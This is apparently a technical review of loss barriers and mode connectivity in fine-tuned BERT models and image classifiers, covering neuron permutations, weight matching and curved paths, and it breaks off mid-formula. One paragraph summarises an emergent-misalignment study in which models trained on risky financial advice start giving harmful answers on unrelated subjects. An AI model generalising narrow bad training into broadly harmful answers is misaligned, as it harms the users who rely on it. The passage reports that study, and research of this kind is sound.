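In the second task, QQP, the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The dataset has about 400,000 pairs. The diagnostic set for QQP, called PAWS-QQP, reorders the words of a question in ways that can change its meaning, as swapping the cities would in a question about trains from Paris to Rome. In the third task, CoLA, the model decides whether a sentence is acceptable English, like "Betsy buttered the toast", or unacceptable, like "Betsy buttered at the toast". The diagnostic sentences for CoLA come from different linguistics papers than the training sentences.

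Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 models on QQP and 48 on CoLA, and used 100 MNLI models that McCoy and colleagues had already published. They first compared the five MNLI models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS with the five that did worst. The models within each group were linearly connected to one another, but the loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose along the straight line between a model from one group and a model from the other.

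### The convexity gap

To compare all the models, Juneja and colleagues defined a new measure, the convexity gap (CG). It builds on barrier height (BH), the largest excess of the loss over the chord. The convexity gap is the greatest barrier height on any segment of the line from model A to model B:

CG(A, B) = max over P and Q of BH(P, Q), where P and Q are points on that line

Barrier height and the convexity gap can differ when the loss dips between the two models. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.40, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.50. The chord is flat at 0.50 and no mixture exceeds it, so the barrier height is zero. But the loss rises 0.10 above the chord between the second and fourth points, so the convexity gap is 0.10. Mixtures of fine-tuned models often have lower loss than the models themselves, so barrier height can miss such rises. The convexity gap is never smaller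 than the barrier height, because the segments it covers include the whole line.

Like barrier height, the gap can be large even when the loss falls along the whole line. This matters little for the MNLI models because they are nearly equal in accuracy on ordinary examples.

Juneja and colleagues also use "basin" in a stricter sense than a set of solutions that are all linearly connected. They require the loss to stay within a small margin of convex for mixtures of any number of models. Even the models that did equally well on HANS do not quite meet this standard, because the loss rises slightly in the middle of the plane through three of them.

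### Two clusters of models

Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gap between every pair of models, using 512 examples and mixing the weights in steps of a tenth. They then applied spectral clustering, which groups models with small gaps between them. On MNLI this gave clusters of 88 and 12 models. The clustering used only ordinary validation examples, with no information about HANS.

The table gives the average score in each cluster. The last column is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation within the larger cluster. F1 balances missed duplicates against false ones, and MCC is a correlation between predicted and correct labels.

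| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 | 2.50 |
| HANS word overlap, accuracy | 0.301 | 0.096 | 1.86 |
| QQP, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.00 |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.40 |
| CoLA, same sources as training, MCC | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.06 |
| CoLA, new sources, MCC | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.60 |

The 12 MNLI models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. Models in the larger cluster are sensitive to syntax, but they use a different shortcut, accepting a hypothesis if it copies a grammatical unit of the premise. A model has to recognise such units to make that mistake, and models that avoid it tend to be in the smaller, word-overlap cluster. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the difference between the clusters as awareness of syntax.

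The paper's label for the better models, "generalizing", overstates how well they do. The larger cluster still gets 70 per cent of the word-overlap pairs wrong, whereas random guessing would get about half wrong.

On MNLI, a model's accuracy on the word-overlap pairs correlates more strongly with its position relative to the centres of the two clusters than with its sharpness, the most that the loss can rise within a tiny distance of its weights. Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness to test whether the word-overlap models simply sit in narrower valleys, so that a line leaving one in any direction climbs quickly. Sharpness has a correlation of 0.242 in size with accuracy on these pairs, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between models. Position relative to the cluster centres has a correlation of 0.674, which accounts for about 45 per cent. The correlation falls to 0.499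 with clusters based on barrier height. It rises slightly, to 0.695, with clusters based on the training loss, so one could look for such groups without any held-out data.

On QQP, the correlation between cluster position and PAWS-QQP performance is 0.642, about the same as on MNLI. But the two clusters differ by only 0.012 in average F1, which seems too small to count as a different strategy.

The CoLA results add very little evidence. One model out of 48 accounts for all the large gaps, and it is the best of them on sentences from new sources. Juneja and colleagues had also chosen a training script for CoLA that produced more pronounced barriers. One outlier is consistent with their account, but it could easily be due to chance.

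### Movement between clusters during training

Juneja and colleagues clustered the QQP models at steps 15,000 and 25,000 of fine-tuning and at the end, step 34,110. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to it. Some of the weaker models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the basins trap training runs, and that a model's final heuristic may be predictable early in training.

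Step 15,000 is "early" only in a loose sense, because it is already 44 per cent of the way through training, and it remains unclear when the models first diverged. "Trap" may also be too strong a word. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for the usual three passes through the data, and its appendix notes that training for more than ten passes at the same learning rate significantly improves HANS scores. Nobody appears to have checked whether models trained for longer move to a different cluster or improve within the same one.

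The results suggest that most runs settle on a heuristic by the middle of fine-tuning. Later gains would then come from refining that heuristic. The runs that drift seem to change heuristics partway through. If a barrier always marks such a change, there should be one between the early and late checkpoints of these runs. Juneja and colleagues compared different runs with each other and did not measure this.

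I can only guess that the barrier would be low, if there is one. Models near the boundary behave a little like both clusters, which suggests a gradual change, and training evidently crossed from one cluster to the other. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths from a word-overlap model to a syntax-aware one along which the loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant, while the loss on HANS peaked partway.

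### Other differences between the clusters

The most serious difficulty is that the clusters also differ in ordinary accuracy. Cluster position correlates more strongly with accuracy on MNLI itself (0.737) than with accuracy on HANS. For QQP, it correlates at 0.859 with ordinary performance and 0.642 with performance on PAWS-QQP. A sceptic could say that barriers separate well-trained models from slightly worse ones, which naturally do badly on hard sentences too.

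Juneja and colleagues reply that all 12 word-overlap models fall at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS, while the best of them is only one standard deviation below on MNLI. This is not very convincing, because the difference between the averages is larger on MNLI. Their better argument is that if the smaller cluster were merely worse, it should also do worse on the constituent part of HANS, but it tends to do better there. They also point out that they measured accuracy and convexity gaps on the same validation examples, which may inflate the link between the two. They have no comparable argument for QQP, and they acknowledge that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the clusters.

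Cluster membership also predicts behaviour imperfectly. Models near the boundary of the larger cluster behave slightly more like word-overlap models than the rest of that cluster does. HANS scores within the cluster have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so models without large barriers between them can still behave quite differently.

Plain distance between the weights does nearly as well as the convexity gap on MNLI, with a correlation of 0.600, and better on QQP, with a correlation of 0.852. Juneja and colleagues consider whether distance is what matters, and find that it rises more steeply with barrier size within clusters than between them. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable, but the experiment does not show which one tracks the heuristic.

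Juneja and colleagues ruled out the numbering of neurons fairly well as an explanation for the loss barriers. They searched for a reordering of neurons within each of BERT's attention heads (parallel units that combine information from different words) that would best match one model to another. The best match they found left every neuron where it was, as expected for models that share a pretrained starting point, but the search could have missed a better one.

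Results from RoBERTa fit less well with the idea that barriers indicate different heuristics. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned versions score roughly 70 to 80 per cent on the word-overlap pairs and form no clear clusters, yet the barriers between them are about as high as those between the BERT models. Two models can therefore have a barrier this high between them without using different strategies, or at least without using strategies that HANS can distinguish.

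Training the classifier head alone before fine-tuning the whole of BERT also removes most of the clustering. Scores on HANS then shift only slightly. Only 12 models in 100 were in the smaller cluster to begin with, so a slight shift is about what one would expect if they joined the others, and it is not good evidence that the barriers had little to do with behaviour.

### Whether fine-tuned models usually share a basin

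Before this work, researchers usually assumed that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up in the same basin, as Neyshabur and colleagues had found for image classifiers. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) still states this as a theorem covering different tasks and training settings, but the claim is an experimental finding, and the BERT models are a counterexample.

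Several recent experiments do find that fine-tuned models stay connected. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares language models trained further by two very different methods, evolution strategies (which tries random changes to the weights) and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning). Accuracy held up at the three intermediate points tested on the line between the resulting models. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) adapts CLIP, a model that links images with text, to small sets of examples that vary with the random seed. Loss was low along the lines between the adapted models, and the best model on a line often beat both endpoints.

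*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "basin" differently, to mean a region in which random changes to the weights leave a model's abilities intact. These basins are more pronounced in larger models. But the direction from one fine-tuned model to another is not random, so such a basin is weak evidence that the two models are linearly connected.

Results are mixed for LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small, restricted update to them. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) finds that barriers between LoRA models grow with training time but stay below 0.35 even after heavy overfitting, and suggests that the restriction keeps the models in the pretrained basin. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) finds distinct barriers between LoRA versions of the language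 model Qwen 2.5, though curved paths avoid them, so the restriction does not guarantee that models stay in that basin.

The amount and kind of further training seem to strongly affect whether a barrier appears. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) interpolates between base language models and their developers' instruction-tuned versions. In four models from three families, the loss changed steadily along the full line, without a barrier. But for two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had gone through extended pretraining on code or mathematics, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats (the units of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) on the way to the base model. These versions may well have new mechanisms, but they have also had much more training, and the barrier alone is not enough to tell which explains it.

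### Later tests that compare behaviour

Few of these studies check whether connected models use the same heuristic, the question that made the BERT result interesting. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) come closer in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They trained 18 language models to show particular behaviours, such as answering in French, by adding one learned vector to each layer. When they trained the same behaviour from two seeds, it persisted along the whole straight line between the two sets of learned vectors. Across 369 such lines, the weakest mixture on each line kept a median of 100 per cent of the gain, even though some pairs of vectors pointed in quite different directions.

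This fits the idea that models which do the same thing in the same way have no barrier between them. It is a weak test, however, because the added vector is the same for every input. Only the frozen model distinguishes between inputs, which leaves little room for two seeds to produce different mechanisms. Gröger and colleagues also score behaviour rather than loss.

*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (Lee, Lee and Hwang, 2026) compares LoRA models trained on a task in English with models trained on the same task in a target language, testing both in the target language. The pairs were mostly connected for judging whether one sentence follows from another and for answering questions about a text, but not for mathematics. Only four mathematics pairs were suitable for the test. Two had a barrier in accuracy between models that performed similarly. In the other two,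 accuracy simply rose towards the model trained in the target language. Lee and colleagues also count these two pairs as disconnected because they require both models to perform equally well.

They then gave the English model 500 mathematics examples in the target language and trained only the first third of its layers. This connected most of the pairs, and training only the middle third also mostly worked. Lee and colleagues infer that the English model lacked particular skills in those layers. That seems plausible, but because training either third was enough, we cannot use the barrier to identify one missing skill.

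Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked more directly for different solutions. Models trained on narrow bad advice often start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under various learning-rate schedules, hoping that some runs would learn the advice equally well but generalise less harmfully. They found no strong example of such a run. They did not measure loss barriers, and they note that the runs may have reached the same minimum or different minima that all generalise harmfully.

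Kwok and colleagues find that BERT models separated by higher barriers also differ more in their internal representations, which supports a link between barriers and what the models compute. They also find that more pretraining does not always make fine-tuning more stable, so RoBERTa's lack of clusters may not be due to its longer pretraining.

### Image classifiers trained on different data

Differences in the data can separate image classifiers too. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, two copies of a network start from the same random weights and train on different halves of a dataset, with the classes arriving in the same order. With small batches, barriers formed between the copies of the deeper networks, even when both halves had the same mix of classes. The networks were not pretrained, so this is not a direct test of fine-tuning.

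When two ResNets from the same basin both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong answer about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for ResNets from different basins. But those from different basins had also started from different random weights, so the basin may not be the cause of the difference.

Larger batches or smaller learning rates lowered the barriers, often to nearly zero, even though the two copies still learned from different pictures. These settings also made the networks more alike, so the lower barriers could reflect a change in what the networks had learned. Mixtures could also perform poorly when the barrier was low. On satellite images, where each copy learned from a different band of light, the barriers were tiny, but the mixtures still lost up to 15 percentage points of accuracy.

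## The view that barriers arise between networks that compute the same thing

The height of a barrier depends on where two networks lie in weight space, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. The straight line between two such settings can pass through networks that compute something else, so a barrier can separate networks that behave identically. Before inferring a new mechanism from a barrier, one therefore has to rule out that the endpoints are the same network written in two ways.

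### Two neurons that swap places

A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with a single input x and two ReLU neurons, each with an input weight w and an output weight v:

f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ ReLU(w₂x)

Let the first neuron have weights (w, v) = (1, 1) and the second (−1, −1). The first neuron then handles positive inputs, the second handles negative ones, and f(x) = x. Swapping the neurons only changes the order of the two terms in the sum, so f(x) is still x.

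On the line between the original network and the swapped one, the first neuron's input and output weights are both 1−2s, and the second neuron's are both −(1−2s). The input and output weights each contribute a factor of 1−2s, so the interpolated network computes (1−2s)²x.

| s | Function of the mixture | Squared error on x = ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25x | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
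| 0.75 | 0.25x | 0.56 |
| 1 | x | 0 |

The barrier is 1 under any of the three baselines. No test on inputs could tell the endpoints apart.

Even a curved path would cross a barrier here, because the network needs one neuron for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and neither can change sign without raising the loss. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves a similar result for networks without non-linearities. If their weight matrices are invertible, some zero-loss solutions have a zero-loss path between them only after reordering the neurons.

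Rescaling can create a higher loss barrier than swapping neurons. Multiplying both input weights by 10 and dividing both output weights by 10 also leaves f(x) = x. Halfway between the original and rescaled networks, the first neuron's weights are 5.5 and 0.55, the averaged network computes about 3x, and the squared error is 4.1. Entezari and colleagues leave rescaling out because SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method) tends to balance the weights on either side of a neuron. SGD does not tend toward any particular ordering of neurons, so the random seed determines which one a run produces.

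*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3,498 possible orderings for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, and 10^55,109 for the image classifier ResNet-50. So two separately trained networks would almost never have their neurons in matching order, even if they had learned exactly the same thing.

### The conjecture of a single basin

Entezari and colleagues conjecture that most solutions SGD finds belong to a set of networks whose hidden units can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two networks in the set. Their formal version applies only to networks above some minimum width. If the conjecture is right, many basins that seem separate are copies of the same basin with the hidden units reordered.

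*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak reading of this view from a strong one. In the weak reading, any two networks can be connected by reordering the neurons of one, while in the strong reading each network has a single neuron ordering that connects it to all the others, as a single basin would require. The paper argues that the earlier evidence supports only the weak reading, though it finds that barriers among three networks fall as the networks get wider.

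Entezari and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for untrained, randomly initialised networks with one hidden layer. The proof bounds the deviation by roughly h^(−1/(2d+4)), where h is the number of hidden neurons and d the number of inputs. This bound shrinks so slowly that halving it for images of 28 × 28 pixels takes about 2^1,572 times as many hidden neurons.

Checking every ordering of a network's neurons is infeasible, since even a layer of 16 neurons has about 20 trillion. Entezari and colleagues therefore took one trained network, shuffled its neurons at random, and compared the barriers between the shuffled copies with the barriers between separately trained networks. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers varied in much the same way with width, depth and dataset.

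We would expect loss barriers between separately trained networks if the networks were copies of each other with their neurons in a different order. But Ainsworth and colleagues object that we might also see barriers if no reordering could remove them. A better test is to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's and see whether the barrier disappears.

### Putting the neurons in matching order

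Ainsworth and colleagues offer three methods for this:

- Activation matching runs the same data through both networks and pairs the neurons in each layer that respond most alike. A standard algorithm finds the best pairing for each layer exactly.
- Weight matching pairs neurons with similar weights and needs no data. Reordering one layer changes the best order for the next, and Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard with more than one hidden layer. Their algorithm improves one layer at a time until no layer can improve further.
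- The straight-through estimator uses gradient descent to look for an ordering that minimises the loss at the midpoint. It gives the lowest barriers but is by far the slowest.

All three removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed it between very wide versions of ResNet-20, a smaller image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. This was the first time anyone had connected two separately trained ResNets without a barrier. A barrier remained between versions of ordinary width. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the barrier fell by 67 per cent.

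### How averaging weakens the signal

Matched networks can still average badly. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, trace much of the problem to what they call variance collapse. A neuron in the first layer of the midpoint network receives the average of what the two matched neurons receive. If those two signals have equal variance and correlation r, the variance of their average is

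(1 + r)/2 × the original variance

If the neurons match perfectly, r = 1 and no variance is lost. Jordan and colleagues typically found r to be about 0.4, which leaves 70 per cent of the variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but they found that the loss of variance compounds with depth. In a 35-layer network, the activations of the last layers hardly varied between inputs, so the network could barely tell its inputs apart.

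The remedy, also called REPAIR, rescales and shifts each neuron in the averaged network so that its mean and spread match the average of the endpoints' values. It uses about 5,000 training examples and requires no further training. The table gives the midpoint network's accuracy, in per cent, with the neurons already in matching order.

| Network and data | Matched only | Matched and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
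| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-20 at 8 times normal width, BatchNorm, CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-20 at 8 times normal width, LayerNorm, CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet-50 at double width, ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 |

BatchNorm and LayerNorm both keep activations within a steady range. LayerNorm recomputes the scaling for every input, which may stop the losses from compounding, while BatchNorm applies fixed values saved from training. The midpoint's accuracy is 32.3 per cent with BatchNorm and 90.3 per cent with LayerNorm. Pairs of networks with BatchNorm seem unlikely to differ that much more in mechanism than pairs with LayerNorm.

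Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that a rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line, so their method explains barriers but does not show that the line has none. A correlation of 0.4 is fairly low, which may mean that the two networks spread the same features differently over their neurons or that they have learned partly different features. Rescaling works in either case.

*Scale-Equivariant Alignment* attributes variance collapse to rescalings that matching does not correct. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because two neurons with the same scale and a correlation of 0.4 still lose 30 per cent of their variance when averaged.

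### How barriers depend on width

Matching works much better for wide networks, presumably because each neuron is more likely to have a close counterpart. Kiss and colleagues report that barriers between ResNet-20 networks remain large after weight matching, at both normal and double width. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) lists greater depth and more complex data as further obstacles. It proposes the weaker conjecture that trained networks form a star domain, a set with a centre from which a straight line to any other member stays inside the set.

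Zhan, Li and Wu show in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* that the barrier after matching in two-layer networks falls, rises and then falls again (a double descent) as the network gets wider.

Very wide networks may not need their neurons matched before averaging. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged separately trained networks with their neurons in the original order. For ResNet-20 at 32 times normal width, accuracy at the midpoint was 2.7 percentage points below that of the endpoints, compared with 5.1 points after weight matching. For VGG-11 at 16 times normal width, the gap was 1.3 points without matching and 7.0 points with it.

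Ito and colleagues explain this by the way signals pass through the averaged weights. In very wide networks, the signals of the two originals barely interfere with each other, but each layer halves them. After L layers, the midpoint network outputs roughly

(1/2)^L × (output of A + output of B)

The midpoint network gives the same answers as an ensemble, which runs both networks and averages their outputs, but its scores are much smaller. This shrinkage alone can cause a loss barrier. Suppose there are ten classes and, in the ensemble's averaged scores, the correct class is 8 above every other, giving a cross-entropy loss of 0.003. With three layers, the midpoint's scores are a quarter of the ensemble's, so the lead falls to 2 and the loss rises to 0.80, even though every answer is still right. Ito and colleagues remove this effect by multiplying all the scores by a constant that they fit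 on held-out data.

A loss barrier can arise without any change in the networks' answers, so accuracy or rescaled loss is worth measuring as well. Two networks can also be linearly connected when their neurons do not correspond at all, so the absence of a barrier is weak evidence of a shared circuit, at least in wide networks.

### The exception for symmetries

Lubana and colleagues can answer the two-neuron example, because their conjecture makes an exception for architectural symmetries such as swapping two neurons. On their account, the conjecture does not apply to most of the barriers above.

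The reply is fair, but it makes the claim hard to apply. To count a barrier as evidence of a different mechanism, researchers would have to show that no symmetry removes it, and failing to find such a symmetry does not show that none exists. Entezari and colleagues and Ainsworth and colleagues both make this point about their own methods. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the single-basin conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for any network of realistic width.

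A search can miss an ordering that exists. Ainsworth and colleagues could not find linear connectivity early in training, but *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) shows that fully connected networks already share a low-loss valley before training starts. Ainsworth and colleagues note that the ordering that reveals this comes from matching the same networks at the end of training.

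Transformers have more symmetries than the matching methods above allow for. An attention head compares words through dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Rotating both sets together leaves every dot product unchanged, so each head has a continuous family of equivalent weights, and reordering neurons covers only a few of them. Kiss and colleagues credit Theus and colleagues (2025) with first demonstrating linear mode connectivity for transformers, using a broader class of symmetries that includes permutations. If a barrier remains between two separately trained transformers after permutation alone, it is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

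Ainsworth and colleagues also give an example that challenges the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues more directly. The task is to say whether a point in a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Two networks solve it perfectly with two hidden layers of two neurons each. One tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. With the weights that Ainsworth and colleagues chose, both networks give the same output everywhere in the square:

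f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)

Reordering and rescaling the neurons cannot remove the barrier between the networks. A short calculation shows that, for any order and positive scale factors, the line between them includes a mixture whose first layer responds to only one direction in the square. That layer gives the same output for some points with different labels, so the mixture must misclassify some of them.

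The two networks compute the same function, so they have the same invariances, but neither reordering nor rescaling removes the barrier between them. The conjecture is false for this pair unless moving a test from one layer to another also counts as an architectural symmetry. But if every way of rewriting a function counts as a symmetry, the conjecture becomes almost empty.

Ainsworth and colleagues built these networks by hand, and they think SGD favours solutions that can be connected without a barrier, so the conjecture might still hold for the networks that training usually produces. The two networks do have different circuits, however, because they apply their tests in opposite orders. Someone who identifies mechanisms with circuits could therefore argue that the barrier correctly indicates a difference in mechanism.

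### Two checkpoints of the same run

Much of this matters less for a transition within one run, where each neuron continues from its own earlier state. Lin and Wang skip alignment in their grokking experiment because the networks they compare share a training history.

Some evidence suggests that neurons tend to keep the same roles during training. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* finds that a single reordering of neurons aligns two separate runs at every step of training. If neurons often swapped roles within a run, a reordering that aligned the early checkpoints would fail to align the later ones, unless both runs happened to make the same swaps. This evidence applies to ordinary training, and neurons could still swap roles during a sharp transition.

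Starting two networks from the same random weights is a weaker guarantee that their neurons will have matching roles, because the neurons do not have roles yet. Altıntaş and colleagues trained pairs of eight-layer networks from identical initial weights, with the data in different orders. The networks had no non-linearities, so they could compute only linear functions. Both networks in each pair classified over 90 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, so they must have computed much the same thing. The error barrier was 0.06 percentage points with SGD at a moderate learning rate, and about 74 points with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

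Altıntaş and colleagues also found that gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training lowered the barrier from 2.9 points to 0.2 for a one-hidden-layer network trained with Adam. This suggests that the first steps largely determine whether two copies stay connected. When comparing two checkpoints from one run, it therefore makes sense to take the earlier one from after these steps.

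Neurons could still trade roles later, and they could do so without the loss ever rising. Suppose the two-neuron network has a third neuron with both weights at zero. The swap can then proceed as follows:

1. The spare neuron's input weight grows to 1, while its output weight stays at 0.
2. The first neuron's output weight falls to 0 as the spare neuron's rises to 1, so the spare neuron takes over the positive inputs.
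3. The first neuron, which no longer affects the output, changes its input weight to −1 and takes over the negative inputs from the second neuron in the same way.
4. The second neuron changes its input weight to 1 and takes over the positive inputs from the spare neuron, which returns to zero.

The network computes f(x) = x throughout, but the straight line between the first and last checkpoints has a loss barrier of 1. Someone who had only those two checkpoints could easily and wrongly conclude that the mechanism had changed.

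Real networks have many more spare neurons, and low-loss paths between differently arranged solutions seem to be common. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found such paths between separately trained networks of many architectures without reordering any neurons. On the path between two ResNet-18 networks, the training loss never rose above 0.006. They also report that a bug in Garipov and colleagues' code limited its curved paths to networks that were already close together, so the newer results are better evidence that these paths exist.

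Training may not follow such a path even if one exists. In grokking, neurons could plausibly change roles because weight decay shrinks those the network no longer uses, which leaves them free to take on new roles. Queries and keys could also rotate together over a long plateau, since the loss is flat in those directions. A very large update might scramble a layer more abruptly.

Activation matching between the two checkpoints can show whether neurons have traded roles. If the best match for nearly every neuron is the same neuron in the other checkpoint, few have. Weight matching needs more care, because the algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues starts from the existing order and may stop there only because no single layer can improve on its own. It is safer to shuffle the later checkpoint's neurons at random, run the algorithm from several different shuffles, and see whether it restores the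 original order. In a handful of trials, the algorithm exactly recovered a known shuffle of a single network. This is a useful control, though it is an easier problem than matching two checkpoints with different weights.

For an attention head, one can compare the product of the query and key matrices at the two checkpoints, because rotating both matrices together doesn't change it. If the products agree much better than the separate matrices do, the head has probably rotated. Variance collapse requires a separate check, because it can occur even when every neuron has kept its position. If a neuron's signals at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.4, averaging the checkpoints weakens them just as averaging separate networks does. To find how much of the barrier comes from weakened signals, one can measure it again after restoring each neuron's mean and spread, and then after rescaling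 the final scores.

If reordering the neurons removes most of the barrier, the neurons have traded roles and the network may well be solving its task as before. If the original order remains the best and these corrections make little difference, symmetry is no longer a very plausible explanation for the barrier.

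## The view that a mechanism can change without any barrier

A network can switch from one feature to another without any rise in loss on the straight line between its old and new weights. A very small model is enough to show this. It multiplies two input features by weights and adds the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The target c is either 1 or −1, and in the training data both features always equal c. The weights (1, 0) fit the data using only the first feature, and the weights (0, 1) fit it using only the second. Any mixture (1−s, s) outputs (1−s)c + sc = c, so the training loss is zero all along the line between the two solutions, and there is no barrier.

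Replacing the first feature with a random value r, which is 1 or −1 independently of c, shows how much a mixture depends on that feature. The output is then wrong by (1−s)(r−c). Half the time r equals c and there is no error, and otherwise r and c differ by 2, so the average squared error is 2(1−s)².

| s | Training loss | Loss with first feature random | Loss with second feature random |
|---|---|---|---|
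| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The two endpoints are invariant to different changes in the input, so they are mechanistically dissimilar. Between them, dependence shifts smoothly from one feature to the other. Measuring the barrier on the counterfactual data would not help, because a linear model's squared error is convex and no dataset could produce a barrier. The counterfactual loss stays below the chord, 2(1−s), and the change appears only in its level.

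### Mechanisms of similar complexity

The same thing can happen in a deep network. If two inputs always equal c in training, a first-layer neuron that gives them weights a and b receives (a + b)c from them. Moving all of the first input's weight to the second in every first-layer neuron, along a straight line, would not change any output on the training data.

Lubana and colleagues allow that a mechanism can change without a barrier when the old and new mechanisms are similarly complex, because the same neurons can then be active in both networks for every training example. Two inputs that are identical in training meet this condition trivially.

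They conclude that if fine-tuning does not take a network across a loss barrier, it can replace a shortcut only with a mechanism of similar complexity, which may well be another shortcut.

They expect these exceptions to be rare because they think gradient descent learns equally simple features together. This holds in the two-feature model if both weights start at zero, since training then ends at (0.5, 0.5). But gradient descent always changes the two weights by the same amount, so any initial difference between them remains. A model that starts at (0.8, −0.2) ends at (1, 0) and ignores the second feature. Long training or weight decay may later bring the second feature in, which would itself be a change of mechanism without a barrier. I therefore expect exceptions to be more common partway through a run than among fully trained networks.

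### Curved paths between separate networks

Curved low-loss paths connect many more networks than straight ones do, including networks that rely on different features. Garipov and colleagues find such a path by repeatedly picking a random point on a curve between two networks and adjusting the curve's bend to lower the loss there. The path is not unique, since two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks placed the bend at points 29.6 apart, compared with a distance of 50 between the networks themselves.

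Predictions can change considerably along these curves. For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40 per cent of the way along the curve. This reduced errors as much as combining the two endpoints. Combining networks that differ only by a rescaling of their weights would not reduce errors, because they would make the same mistakes.

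*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) found similar paths with AutoNEB, a method from chemistry. AutoNEB places a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between the endpoints and moves each one downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that none slides towards an endpoint. Where the loss between neighbours is still high, it adds more networks.

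Draxler and colleagues connected ten separately trained networks for each architecture. On CIFAR-10, the training loss of ResNet-20 averaged 0.016 at the endpoints and peaked at 0.032 on the paths, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. Paths were less flat on CIFAR-100, where the loss of ResNet-56 rose from 0.043 to 0.298. Deeper and wider networks generally had lower peaks. Draxler and colleagues conjecture that all weight settings with a loss below some small threshold form a single connected region.

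They attribute this to spare capacity in large networks. If one weight changes slightly, the many others can adjust to compensate, and repeating this can move a network far from its original weights with little increase in loss.

Both sets of experiments now look less reliable. Besides the bug in Garipov and colleagues' code, Tian and colleagues report that AutoNEB gave inconsistent results. In four runs with its original settings, the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

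Tian and colleagues' own method works layer by layer. It moves a layer slightly towards the target network, rescales its weights to restore their original spread, and trains for a few steps to bring the loss back down. Repeating these steps eventually reaches the target. The method gave consistent results on newer architectures, including a small transformer for images, and could connect networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay. They suggest that all networks trained by SGD may lie in one connected low-loss region, though they have no proof.

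On the ResNet-18 path, the test loss rose even though the training loss stayed low. The networks along the path must therefore treat unseen images differently from the endpoints, despite fitting the training images about as well. Draxler and colleagues' original conjecture thus has better support than it did in 2018, but a curved path between two networks is still almost no evidence that they share a mechanism.

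### The path that training itself takes

There is usually no need to search for a path between two checkpoints of the same run. Once the network has fitted its training data, the weights it passes through between the checkpoints form a path of low training loss, provided that the loss stays low throughout. Grokking takes place along such a path, so the network that memorised its answers and the later one that generalises are mode connected on the training data, whether or not the mechanism changed.

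Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives a simple reason to expect the loss to stay low. With weight decay, training minimises

L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

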